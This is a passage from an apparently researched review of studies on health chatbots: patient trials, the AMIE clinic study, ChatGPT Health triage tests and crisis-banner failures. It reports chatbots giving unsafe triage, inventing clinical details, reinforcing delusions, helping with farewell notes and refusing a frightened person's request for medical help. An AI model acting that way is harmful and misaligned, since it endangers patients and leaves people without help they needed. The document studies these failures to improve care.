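| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Relevant condition came up in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action, given the full scenario |
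|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the three models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but in only 69% when a person had to describe the problem. People named one in their own final answers in about a third of cases at most. The larger drop came after a model had named a relevant condition.

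To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the opening message left out information the chatbot needed, and the person added symptoms later in only seven of those, sometimes because the chatbot asked. The chatbots also made mistakes. In one conversation, the chatbot gave part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number, though everyone in the trial lived in the UK. The most serious mistake came after two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. One reply correctly sent the person to emergency care, and the other advised lying down in a dark room.

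People then had trouble picking out the useful suggestions. An average conversation contained 2.21 possible conditions, of which 34.0% were relevant. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of these were relevant, only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions. Two people seem to have relied on the chatbot's manner, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The chatbot might have prevented some of these errors by checking what people had understood, as doctors should.

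The usual tests would not have revealed the problem. Bean and colleagues scored the same models on 236 exam-style questions about the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. The researchers also reran the trial with an LLM playing each participant. The chatbots did better with these simulated people than with real ones, and the two sets of results correlated only weakly. Developers often test chatbots on simulated patients because it is quick and cheap, but these results suggest that such tests could easily miss the failures that matter most to patients.

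The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or persistently. All three models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. More medical knowledge alone would have changed little, because the models already had most of the knowledge they needed. Newer models may be better at asking questions and checking answers, but showing that would take another trial with real people.

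### Twelve conversations, marked like a medical school interview

In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026) examined how the chatbots in HELP-Med treated the people they talked with. They scored twelve of the trial's 1,800 conversations using the Interactional Competencies – Medical Doctors instrument (IC-MD), which assesses how applicants to medical school deal with patients. Examiners normally apply it to video recordings, so the researchers adapted it for text.

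The researchers chose two of the ten scenarios and looked for the longest conversations. For each model and scenario, they included one conversation in which the person then chose the right action and one in which the person did not. Two experts, who did not know the model or the outcome, rated each conversation as minus, neutral or plus on four measures.

| Score | What the raters looked for | Result |
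|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Signs of empathy, validation of feelings, a sense of being accepted and safe | Mixed |
| Structuring | Well-timed questions, important points first, explanations suited to the person | Poor |
| Non-intrusiveness | Respect for the person's choices, with active involvement or information that fits their concerns | Mixed |
| Non-hostility | Polite and respectful language, no evasion that could feel like rejection | Strong |

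The good result for non-hostility is less impressive than it looks. In a doctor, the score reflects how well someone controls their irritation, but the chatbots showed no irritation. The raters instead looked for replies that a patient might take as a rebuff, such as ignoring an important question or repeatedly sending the person elsewhere, and gave these a neutral mark rather than a negative one. They also disagreed more on this score than on any other. When one chatbot returned an empty reply, one rater saw a technical fault and the other saw hostile behaviour, and a patient at home would have no way to tell which it was.

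On non-intrusiveness, the chatbots respected people's freedom to decide. They recommended steps without telling people they had to take them, and they left room for questions. But they rarely involved people in the decision by asking what they thought or wanted.

Most of the conversations were polite and factual, with little response to emotion. When the chatbots did express sympathy, they often did so at the wrong moment. They would say they were "sorry to hear" about the first symptom but offer no sympathy later, when they raised an alarming diagnosis. Studies that rate a single reply would miss this problem, since the first reply is the most likely to include sympathy.

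In one conversation, a participant described abdominal pain so bad it left them curled up. The chatbot wrote that the symptoms were "likely to be short-lived". The participant replied that the pain had gone on for months and that they had vomited twice in the past week. The chatbot then called this "a cause for concern" and mentioned stomach ulcers, but did not acknowledge that its assessment had changed. The participant asked twice whether they needed to be seen that day. Both times the chatbot apologised and said it could find no information.

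Another participant, playing a 26-year-old new mother, began by asking for urgent medical help. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice. When she described exhaustion and breathlessness, it told her that these were common symptoms of angina or a heart attack. When she added that she had almost fainted and looked pale, it listed dehydration, heat exhaustion, anaemia and low blood sugar, but did not say whether she should still worry about her heart. She then asked if her situation was urgent, and it left her to judge.

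Both conversations show the chatbots' main weakness, poor structuring. Amelung and colleagues describe people who had to sort through disjointed and sometimes conflicting information and judge how urgent their own case was while managing their fear. A doctor would do much of that work for the patient. This is partly a failure of compassion, because deciding what matters most is a large part of the help a frightened person needs.

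A warm manner did not guarantee this help. In a conversation that the researchers print as a good example of sensitivity, a participant reported "a pain in my tummy". The chatbot sympathised, asked about food and stress, and wrote, "Maybe we can figure out what's causing the pain together!" The participant said the pain was bad, lasted up to an hour and seemed to follow big meals. The chatbot suggested indigestion, smaller meals and a walk after eating, but asked nothing more about the pain. Its next reply was empty. It recommended seeing a GP only after the participant raised the idea.

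Amelung and colleagues doubt that chatbots should imitate a doctor's sympathy at all. People in the transcripts often typed single words or changed the subject without explanation, as they might with a search engine, and did not seem to expect the chatbot to care. Earlier research had found that some people consider feigned emotion offensive. Amelung and colleagues suggest that developers focus less on apologies and condolences and more on gathering the right context and balancing alarming statements with information that puts them in proportion.

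The researchers also conclude that current LLMs lack the skills to serve as health advisers. Twelve conversations with models from 2024 are far too few to establish that. They chose the longest conversations, which may be more likely to have gone wrong, and had no doctors' conversations for comparison.

### A chatbot in a Boston clinic

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) has the structure those conversations lacked. In an earlier simulation with actors playing patients, it outscored primary care physicians on 25 of the 26 qualities the actors rated, though the physicians had to work by text chat, which few of them were used to. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) then tried AMIE with real patients at Healthcare Associates, a large primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Their study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational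 diagnostic AI*, ran from April to November 2025 and was published in The Lancet in October 2026.

This version of AMIE ran on Google's general Gemini 2.5 models, with no further training on medical material. Its conversational skill came from detailed instructions that took each chat through five phases:

1. AMIE greets the patient and asks about the main complaint.
2. It takes a history, choosing each question according to what it still needs to know.
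3. It summarises its understanding and invites the patient to correct it.
4. It presents possible diagnoses, with clear disclaimers, as matters to discuss with the doctor.
5. It checks that the patient has understood and answers further questions.

The second and third phases address the first problem in HELP-Med, that people left out details the chatbot needed. The fifth addresses the second problem, that people misjudged what they had read. The developers refined AMIE partly on simulated patients, a method that gave misleading results in HELP-Med, but also on extensive feedback from clinicians.

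Patients who had booked an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE by text from home, up to five days before the visit. A physician watched every chat live through a video call with screen sharing, out of the patient's sight, and could interrupt if there was a risk of harm to the patient or someone else, if the chat caused marked distress, if there was potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the same physician talked with the patient, cleared up any confusion and corrected any errors. The clinician who saw the patient at the appointment received the transcript and a summary.

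Of the 114 patients who began a session, 100 completed it, and 98 of those went on to their appointment. No supervisor had to stop a chat. This is reassuring, but 100 chats are too few to rule out a fairly common problem. If each chat had the same probability p of needing a stop, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 100. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and at that rate a chat before each one would have led to more than 40 stops.

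Supervisors sometimes had to add something without stopping the chat, but reports differ on how often. Brodeur and colleagues, in the preprint, report three remarks. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. News reports on the Lancet version give higher figures. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, the chatbot invented something in one conversation, and clinical information was added in five. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. The higher figures may include additions made in the conversation afterwards, but neither news report explains the difference. Either way,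 a few patients in every hundred needed a doctor to fill in or correct what AMIE had told them.

In the preprint, a clinician rated one patient's preparation with AMIE "somewhat harmful". According to Hits Radio, this was because the chatbot had listed cancer as a possible diagnosis, which made the patient anxious. A list of possible diagnoses is useful to a doctor, who knows that most of them will turn out to be wrong, but a patient may have to live with it for up to five days before the appointment. The supervisors also worried that AMIE might validate a patient's health anxiety too readily.

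### What the Boston patients and doctors thought

Patients rated AMIE's conversation on several standard questionnaires, including one that the General Medical Council designed for doctors. Most ratings were favourable on nearly every item, and on the General Medical Council's questionnaire fewer than one in ten were unfavourable on any item. On the two exceptions, many patients chose a middle answer, unsure whether AMIE would keep their information confidential and whether it was honest and trustworthy.

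Both doubts matter for compassionate care, but they are hard to interpret. A patient who gave a middle answer may have been suspicious, or may not have known how to judge the honesty of a computer program. In interviews, patients raised concerns about privacy and asked for clearer information about what happens to their data.

Twenty patients gave interviews. Many were sceptical at first, and they often described AMIE as empathetic and human-like. They liked its plain language and detailed questions, which made them feel understood, and some found it less intimidating than a clinician.

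All of these ratings probably overstate AMIE's performance somewhat. Patients filled in the questionnaire after a physician had talked with them and dealt with any problems, so their ratings may partly reflect how they felt about the physician. Physicians who read the transcripts gave AMIE even higher marks than the patients did.

The clinicians who saw the patients were also mostly positive. Those who had read the transcript and returned a survey found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits, and in 57% of the visits they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. In interviews, ten of them described patients who arrived with their thoughts organized, which left more time for counselling and made it easier to build rapport. They compared the summaries to the work of a third-year medical student.

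The transcripts did not always save time. They often arrived outside the hours clinicians set aside for preparation, so some clinicians had to review the same patient more than once. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, clinicians said they had not managed to read the transcript. Model-drafted replies to patients' messages also had a mixed effect on workload in the trial run described earlier. In both cases, the doctor still had to read the model's text and take responsibility for it.

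Mike Schaekermann, one of the researchers, announced the study on Google's blog in a post titled *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). The title overstates the evidence. The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how the appointments would have gone without AMIE. Support for better relationships comes mainly from interviews with patients who had volunteered and with the ten clinicians who had seen the most of these patients. Many of the researchers work for Google, and its parent company paid for the study.

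The patients were also an easier group than a clinic normally sees. They had to speak English, own a computer, have a single complaint and already be registered with the practice, and triage staff had ruled out emergencies. About half of the participants were under 50, although people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits. Supervisors noticed that older patients often needed much longer because they typed slowly and had more illnesses and medicines to describe.

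The researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint, because nobody had validated AMIE for psychiatric problems. Even so, two patients, one pregnant and one with a mental health concern, got through the screening and had to leave the study partway through their chats. In both cases, the complaint on the chart differed from what the patient wanted to discuss. People often give a receptionist a safer reason for a visit than the true one. A clinic therefore cannot rely on screening appointments to keep distressed patients from reaching a chatbot, so the chatbot must be able to respond to them appropriately.

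Physicians compared AMIE's treatment plans, which neither patients nor their clinicians saw, with the clinicians' own plans, without knowing which were which. They rated the two about equally appropriate and safe, but found AMIE's less practical and less cost-effective. Practicality depends partly on whether a plan fits the patient's work, money and home life. The clinicians had more information, including an examination and often the patient's history with the practice, so the gap may reflect AMIE's missing information as much as poor judgement.

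Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the UK's Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that because the supervision was so close, it is unclear how safe or effective AMIE would be without it. The researchers agree that their evidence does not yet support letting a chatbot diagnose, triage or manage patients on its own. Having a physician watch every chat in full also saves the clinic no time.

### Lighter supervision, and weeks of use

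Brodeur and colleagues describe several less demanding arrangements that other services have tried. Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan, answers patients directly, but a physician must rate each reply within 15 minutes. Hippocratic AI's systems handle only low-risk tasks that involve no diagnosis and can hand a patient over to a nurse. When patients gave their history to an LLM before seeing a specialist, consultations became more efficient and patients felt their care was better coordinated.

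Patients want different things from a chatbot. In interviews that Brodeur and colleagues cite, some people, particularly those from groups with historical reasons to distrust health care, trusted a health system's chatbot more because it was convenient and did not judge them. A review of patients' views found that others feared losing personal contact. Replacing a clinic's nurse with a chatbot could therefore make care feel safer to some patients but less personal to others.

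Most people who consult a chatbot do so without any clinic's involvement, and an illness usually outlasts a single conversation. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, asked 25 patients with various conditions to keep a diary of how they used LLMs over four weeks, and then interviewed them. The patients used LLMs in four ways:

- to weigh up decisions about care, including whether to question a clinician's advice;
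- to prepare for conversations with clinicians;
- to make sense of medical language;
- to find emotional support and company.

The same patient might do all four at different times. Cao and colleagues give the example of someone with a perforated eardrum whose use of an LLM changed as treatment went on.

These patients could turn to an LLM between appointments, when they were trying to understand what a doctor had told them or were worried and had nobody to ask. Cao and colleagues found that using one could give patients more confidence and change the balance of power with their clinicians. The researchers recommend that developers design for a relationship that lasts through an illness, while guarding against misinformation.

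Their study describes what patients did and felt, but it cannot show whether using LLMs made them healthier or less distressed. The researchers told everyone at the outset that LLMs supplement professional care rather than replace it, so these patients may have been more careful than most. The diaries covered only four weeks, which is short for a chronic illness. They cannot show whether someone who turns to a chatbot for company every night is more likely, over a year, to come to depend on it or to stop using it.

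## Do chatbots notice distress and social need, and act on them?

To help someone in distress, a chatbot has to detect the need, respond to it in words, and then act on it by asking a further question, giving a crisis line or bringing in a person. It can do the first two and fail at the third. If a patient writes that she can't see the point of going on and the chatbot replies "That sounds exhausting", it has recognised the feeling but given her no help. Sinclair's patients would probably have called that reply empathy and wanted more.

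Some recent benchmarks score recognising distress separately from acting on it. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on whether they could recognise a crisis and judge its severity, and on whether their replies moved from ordinary support to urgent help. For *DistressBench* (2026), licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and researchers tested 25 models on them. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one action that the clinicians had asked for, such as naming a particular crisis service. In most of these conversations the model still offered some route to help, so the share of people left with none would be much smaller.

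### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how well it judged urgency. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published the results that February in Nature Medicine as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

The team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. The team tested each of these 60 cases under 16 conditions, which combined four details: whether the patient was Black or white, was a man or a woman, mentioned someone playing down the symptoms, and faced a barrier such as having no insurance or transport. This produced 960 responses.

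Three physicians used published guidelines to decide how urgently the patient in each vignette needed care. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. In the other half, which had one right answer, ChatGPT Health did best on cases in the middle of the urgency range.

| Right advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
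| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The 51.6% figure that made headlines is an under-triage rate, the share of responses in which ChatGPT Health advised less urgent care than the case needed. In all 33 of these responses, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

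ChatGPT Health also made the opposite error, with 64.8% of its responses to people who could have stayed at home telling them to seek care. DHInsights (2026) correctly reports this error rate as 65%, but it has also been reported as 35%, which is the share of these responses that were right. About 35 responses sent people to the emergency room who needed only a doctor's appointment within two days, so Healthcare Brew's (2026) statement that ChatGPT Health sent nobody there without an emergency can be true only of the milder cases.

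The emergency figure is based on only two scenarios. One patient had a worsening asthma attack, and the other had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. It often described the danger correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. The asthma patient had wheezed for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and in one version the measurements suggested that the patient's breathing was failing. Several replies described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

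A journal referee objected that this was a small basis for the main claim, so the team added four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Across all six scenarios, the under-triage rate falls to 33 in 192, or about 17%. Neither this rate nor the earlier one applies to emergencies in general, since both depend heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

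In the borderline vignettes, ChatGPT Health also changed its advice more often when someone had played down the symptoms (13.3% of responses, compared with 3.3% otherwise). Only 21 of these 40 changes were towards less urgent care, so the changes did not simply follow that person's view.

### OpenAI's reply and a re-test

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the design was "a misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT performs in real use. The company told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it at the time. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) instead states that 40 million people a day were using the tool. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) had reported that number for ChatGPT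 as a whole, two days before ChatGPT Health existed.

OpenAI's complaint about the design is partly justified. The prompt told the chatbot to use only the information in the message, to choose one of four letters, and to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. This ruled out asking questions, which is often the most useful response to a worrying description. When referees made a similar criticism, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that their tidy, complete vignettes were a best case, so real patients would probably get worse advice. HELP-Med partly supports this, since people in that trial often left out details the chatbot needed. But a chatbot that can ask questions may recover some of those details.

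In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations. They varied the wording of the question and the form of the answer, and the under-triage rate on the four emergency vignettes changed a great deal.

| Wording | Form of answer | Emergency under-triage |
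|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 20.8% |

The answers behind the 50% were more helpful than that score suggests, although it looks like a replication of the original result. When the models were given the patient's own wording, every answer counted as under-triage advised being seen the same day, which was scored as "within 24–48 hours". For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the free-text answers made the next step depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and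 37% included at least one direct question.

A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers rated 20 of 23 as safe and disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. Three other doctors and a set of guidelines support sending the patient there, so the right answer for this case remains in dispute. If the original team is right, the newer models often made the same error. Under every format, at least two thirds of their responses to the symptoms-only asthma case recommended less than emergency care.

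The re-test has limits too. Every exchange ended after the first reply, so the results don't show whether the models would have used the patient's answers well. The researchers didn't test ChatGPT Health itself or its crisis banner. They have also withdrawn an earlier version's claim that natural wording fixes the models' triage. Their results still show that the 52% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would miss a real emergency.

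### A crisis banner that appeared erratically

The format is a less likely explanation for the findings on suicide. When ChatGPT Health detects a crisis, it can show a banner below its reply with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline in the US. In one scenario, a patient had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none when the patient also reported normal laboratory results. Such results are no evidence that someone is safe from suicide. The triage advice was the same in both versions, so the system had rated the case as equally urgent each time but failed to show the banner in one version.

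After a referee asked for more cases, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven suicidal scenarios in both versions. The banner appeared in only 41 of the 224 responses (18%). It never appeared in the 32 responses to a sleep-deprived new parent or the 32 to someone who had lost a job. These counts cover only the banner, and a reply without it may still have mentioned a crisis line.

Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, said in Mount Sinai's announcement that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The pooled results only weakly support this. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) where the patient had identified a method, in 23 of 96 (24%) where the patient had active suicidal thoughts without a method, and in two of 32 (6%) where the thoughts were passive. All 23 banners for active thoughts without a method came from a single scenario about depression that had not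 responded to treatment. The researchers wrote in their reply to the referees that they had found no systematic relationship with severity. It is fairer to call the alerts erratic, which is still a serious problem because patients and clinicians can't rely on a safeguard whose behaviour they can't predict.

### Did newer models lose their empathy?

When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, thousands of users protested that the newer models were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this complaint on three OpenAI models. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios on topics including grief, panic attacks, loneliness and self-harm, each with ten scripted user messages. Each model went through every scenario five times, which gave 2,100 replies in total. An automated judge scored each reply from 1 to 10.

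| Mean score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

Empathy did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.115), though the two newer models scored slightly higher in the mental health scenarios. Crisis detection improved, but advice safety fell. Gaps between the models were sometimes much larger than the averages suggest. In a scenario about a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for crisis detection on the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o did much better near the end, when the danger was explicit, which raised its conversation average to 6.76.

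The fall in advice safety is harder to interpret because the judge marked replies down both for harmful advice and for going beyond what a non-clinician should offer. In the panic scenario, the score dropped from 9.68 for GPT-4o to 7.64 for GPT-5-mini. Some of that drop may come from risky overreach, and some from the practical help that patients want from a compassionate response.

These results don't prove that the protesters were wrong, either. All three models scored near the top of the empathy scale, which left little room to detect a difference, and the people who missed GPT-4o may have missed something other than its empathy. Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, so users remembered its occasional outstanding replies. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and it did not attract a similar following. The researchers attribute that to where the models were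 used, since few ordinary users talked to o4-mini. The first author's company also makes the automated judge, and the study did not check the judge's scores against human experts.

A much larger independent evaluation, published by the research organisation Transluce in August 2026, supports the finding on crises. It covered 77 model variants and more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Newer models almost never endorsed or assisted suicide, and they helped people to reach human support more often than older ones. The newer models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

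The remaining problems often arose when a model treated the person's situation as a practical task and missed the reason for the request. Recent models still helped with a story about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about themselves, and a few helped with farewell notes. Simulated patients gave overly favourable results in HELP-Med, so Transluce's exact rates may not carry over to real users, although it used anonymised data about real conversations to make its simulations more realistic.

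### Bringing in another person

A crisis line helps only if someone contacts it, and some people tell nobody but the chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before she died, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but hid them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. In such a case, even a kind answer from the chatbot leaves everyone else unaware. A human clinician who was the only one told would try hard to bring in someone else.

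OpenAI has since added a feature that lets ChatGPT contact a person the user trusts. *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported that the setup might be difficult for someone already in crisis. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) described a test of ChatGPT's protections for teenagers in which the alerts did not reach parents. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media had found failures in five key areas.

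A clinic's chatbot can alert a nurse, but a consumer chatbot has to rely on contacts the user entered earlier, probably while feeling well and seeing no need for them. Asking every user for a contact at the start, and clearly explaining when the chatbot would use it, would help more people than offering a setting they have to look for.

### Breaking bad news

Patients can be distressed without being in crisis. They now often read serious results online before anyone has explained them, as the woman with the biopsy did. The table applies the six steps of the SPIKES guide, in order, to her case.

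| Step | What a clinician does | What a chatbot could do for her at eleven at night |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Finds a private place, allows time, asks whether she wants someone with her | Ask whether she is alone, and whether she wants to go through the result now or wait for the clinic |
| Perception | Asks what she already understands | Ask what her doctor told her before the biopsy |
| Invitation | Asks how much she wants to know | Offer a choice between the meaning of one word and the whole report |
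| Knowledge | Warns her that the news is bad, then gives it in small pieces and plain language | Confirm that carcinoma is a kind of cancer; leave stages and treatments until she asks |
| Emotions | Stops, acknowledges the feeling and lets her respond | Answer her fear before adding facts; ask what frightens her most |
| Strategy and summary | Agrees on a next step and checks that she has understood | Draft the note to the clinic; restate what she knows and what only her doctor can tell her |

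The patient portal has already broken this order by giving her the knowledge first, with no warning and nobody there to respond. A chatbot can't undo that, but it can go back to the second and third steps before it adds any information. The poor reply in the first section skipped those steps and went straight to chemotherapy.

Following the steps rigidly would also be a mistake. If she asks what "carcinoma" means, she has already given the invitation, and responding with three questions would feel evasive. It would be better to answer in a sentence, then ask what she has been told and whether she wants to hear more. The good reply in the first section roughly follows this pattern, but it leaves out the question about what she already understands.

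The fifth step of SPIKES is harder in text. A doctor can see that a patient has stopped listening, but a chatbot can detect only that she hasn't typed anything, so it has to keep the first message short and ask how she is before continuing. SPIKES also calls for sympathy right after the bad news, where the HELP-Med chatbots often left it out.

In half of the prompts in the ChatGPT Health test, the patient had also just seen results on a patient portal, but the required format did not allow the chatbot to ask what the patient understood or wanted to know.

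### Reassurance and health anxiety

Accurate reassurance comforts most patients, but it can help sustain health anxiety, a persistent fear of serious illness. The relief fades, a new doubt appears, and the person asks again. Therapists therefore usually help such patients to check and ask less, and to tolerate some uncertainty. A doctor's limited hours restrain this cycle somewhat, but a chatbot will answer the same question at any hour, as often as the person asks it, and a model trained to please its users is unlikely to stop reassuring them.

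Chatbots can also cause alarm. In the Mount Sinai test, when people who could safely have stayed at home described only their symptoms and history, ChatGPT Health told them to seek care in 95.3% of responses. Including vital signs and test results cut that to 34.4%, but few people have these to hand. Someone who fears illness would therefore tend to be told to see a doctor about almost anything.

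This does not show that chatbots make health anxiety worse over time. The Mount Sinai team started a new conversation for every response. In Boston, supervisors worried about AMIE's effect on health anxiety, but each patient had only one chat. Repeated questioning therefore could not develop in either study. A useful trial would follow anxious people for weeks and record how they felt after each answer and how often they came back with the same fear.

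Suppose the woman's biopsy had been clear, and she asked for the fifth time that night whether the laboratory could have mixed up the samples. Another paragraph about error rates would probably calm her only briefly. A more caring reply might gently point out that she has asked this several times and the answers don't seem to help for long. It could then ask what she would do with the evening if she left the question until morning, and offer to help her talk to her doctor about the worry itself. The chatbot should check for new symptoms before doing any of this, because anxious people also become ill.

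### Emotional dependence

People can also come to depend on a chatbot for company. Keeman and Keeman cite a Harvard Business School study of people who used Replika, a companion chatbot. These users were more satisfied with their relationship with Replika than with their close friendships, and only close family ranked higher. About 37% described their Replika as a partner. When an update changed its behaviour, many reported feeling loss and betrayal. The protests over GPT-4o suggest that people form similar attachments to general chatbots.

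Such attachment may still do some people good. An early trial of Woebot, a mental health chatbot, found that it significantly reduced symptoms of depression in young adults. But satisfaction among people who chose to keep using a companion chatbot cannot show whether it made them less lonely or replaced people who might have done so. Lonely people may simply be more likely to use one heavily. To separate these explanations, researchers have to randomly assign people to different kinds or amounts of use and measure their contact with other people as well as their mood.

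How a chatbot responds to signs of dependence is easier to test. In one of Keeman and Keeman's scenarios, a lonely retiree checks in every day and comes to rely on the chatbot. By the eighth reply, GPT-4o's score for detecting trouble had fallen from 10 to 4, while GPT-5-mini's was still 9.87. The early messages were not alarming and the signs built up slowly, so a chatbot that judged each message alone would miss them. Across all the scenarios, the three models scored at least 9.8 out of 10 for keeping appropriate limits on the relationship, so a chatbot can evidently be clear that it is a program and still overlook how isolated the person has become.

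A good response would take an interest in the rest of the person's life. For the retiree, that might mean asking who he used to see, helping him write to one of them, and asking the next day whether he sent the message. Abruptly refusing to chat could feel like one more rejection. But companies have a commercial incentive not to encourage these friendships, because users who go back to their friends may spend less time on the service.

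### Money, transport and help at home

Many patients cannot follow good advice because of cost, distance or duties at home. The Mount Sinai test is one of the few here that varied whether prompts mentioned such barriers. Half did, and this made no significant difference to how urgently ChatGPT Health advised seeking care. Among clear cases that needed a doctor within two days or sooner, it under-triaged 14.3% of those with a barrier and 17.0% of those without. The estimate was imprecise, but its direction is reassuring because these barriers do not make a patient's illness less urgent.

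That covers only part of what the patient needs, because the urgency should stay the same but the plan has to change. "Go to the emergency department now" is correct advice for someone with a severe asthma attack and no car, but the patient still has to work out how to get there. The researchers scored the letter and did not examine whether the explanation suggested an ambulance, a neighbour or a hospital that treats people who can't pay, so a chatbot could have received full marks without mentioning the obstacle.

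Axios describes people who gave a chatbot their itemised medical bills and found duplicate charges, wrong codes and breaches of the rules of Medicare, the US public insurance programme. Few doctors have time for this kind of practical help. But successes like these spread online more readily than failures, and they don't show how often a chatbot invents an error or misses a real one.

Loneliness and caring for others appear in the tests mainly as background to a crisis. The sleep-deprived new parent in the Mount Sinai scenarios needed a crisis line and someone to take the baby for a night. The person who had lost a job may have needed advice about benefits and insurance as well as help with suicide risk. The researchers recorded the triage level and the banner, so a reply that addressed these causes would have scored no better than one that ignored them. Keeman and Keeman's judge likewise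 scored whether a model noticed the retiree's distress, but gave no separate mark for helping him find company.

A fairer test would have each patient hold back an obstacle until the chatbot asked, as in the harder version of the biopsy case. Clinicians or social workers could then score whether the chatbot asked, whether it changed the plan, and whether the help it suggested existed near the patient and was open to them. The last check is easy to neglect, but a kind and well-written reply can still send a patient to a closed service and waste a morning they may not be able to spare.

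## Does training a model to sound caring make it less accurate?

In several experiments, models made more mistakes after researchers trained them to sound caring. It is disputed whether warmth itself reduces accuracy or whether any retraining does, whatever the tone of the new examples. If retraining is the cause, better training data could avoid most of the loss, but if warmth is, a developer has to give up some accuracy to get a kinder chatbot.

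### How developers produce a caring tone

The easiest way to make a model sound caring is to put instructions in the system prompt, the text it receives before the user's first message. This takes minutes, but the effects are hard to predict. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same instructions to sound warm in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. GPT-4o-mini's score on general knowledge fell from 73% to 62%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, improved at school mathematics (from 39% to 65%), probably because the detailed prompt also helped it reason in steps, but its score for medical reasoning fell from 43% to 22%.

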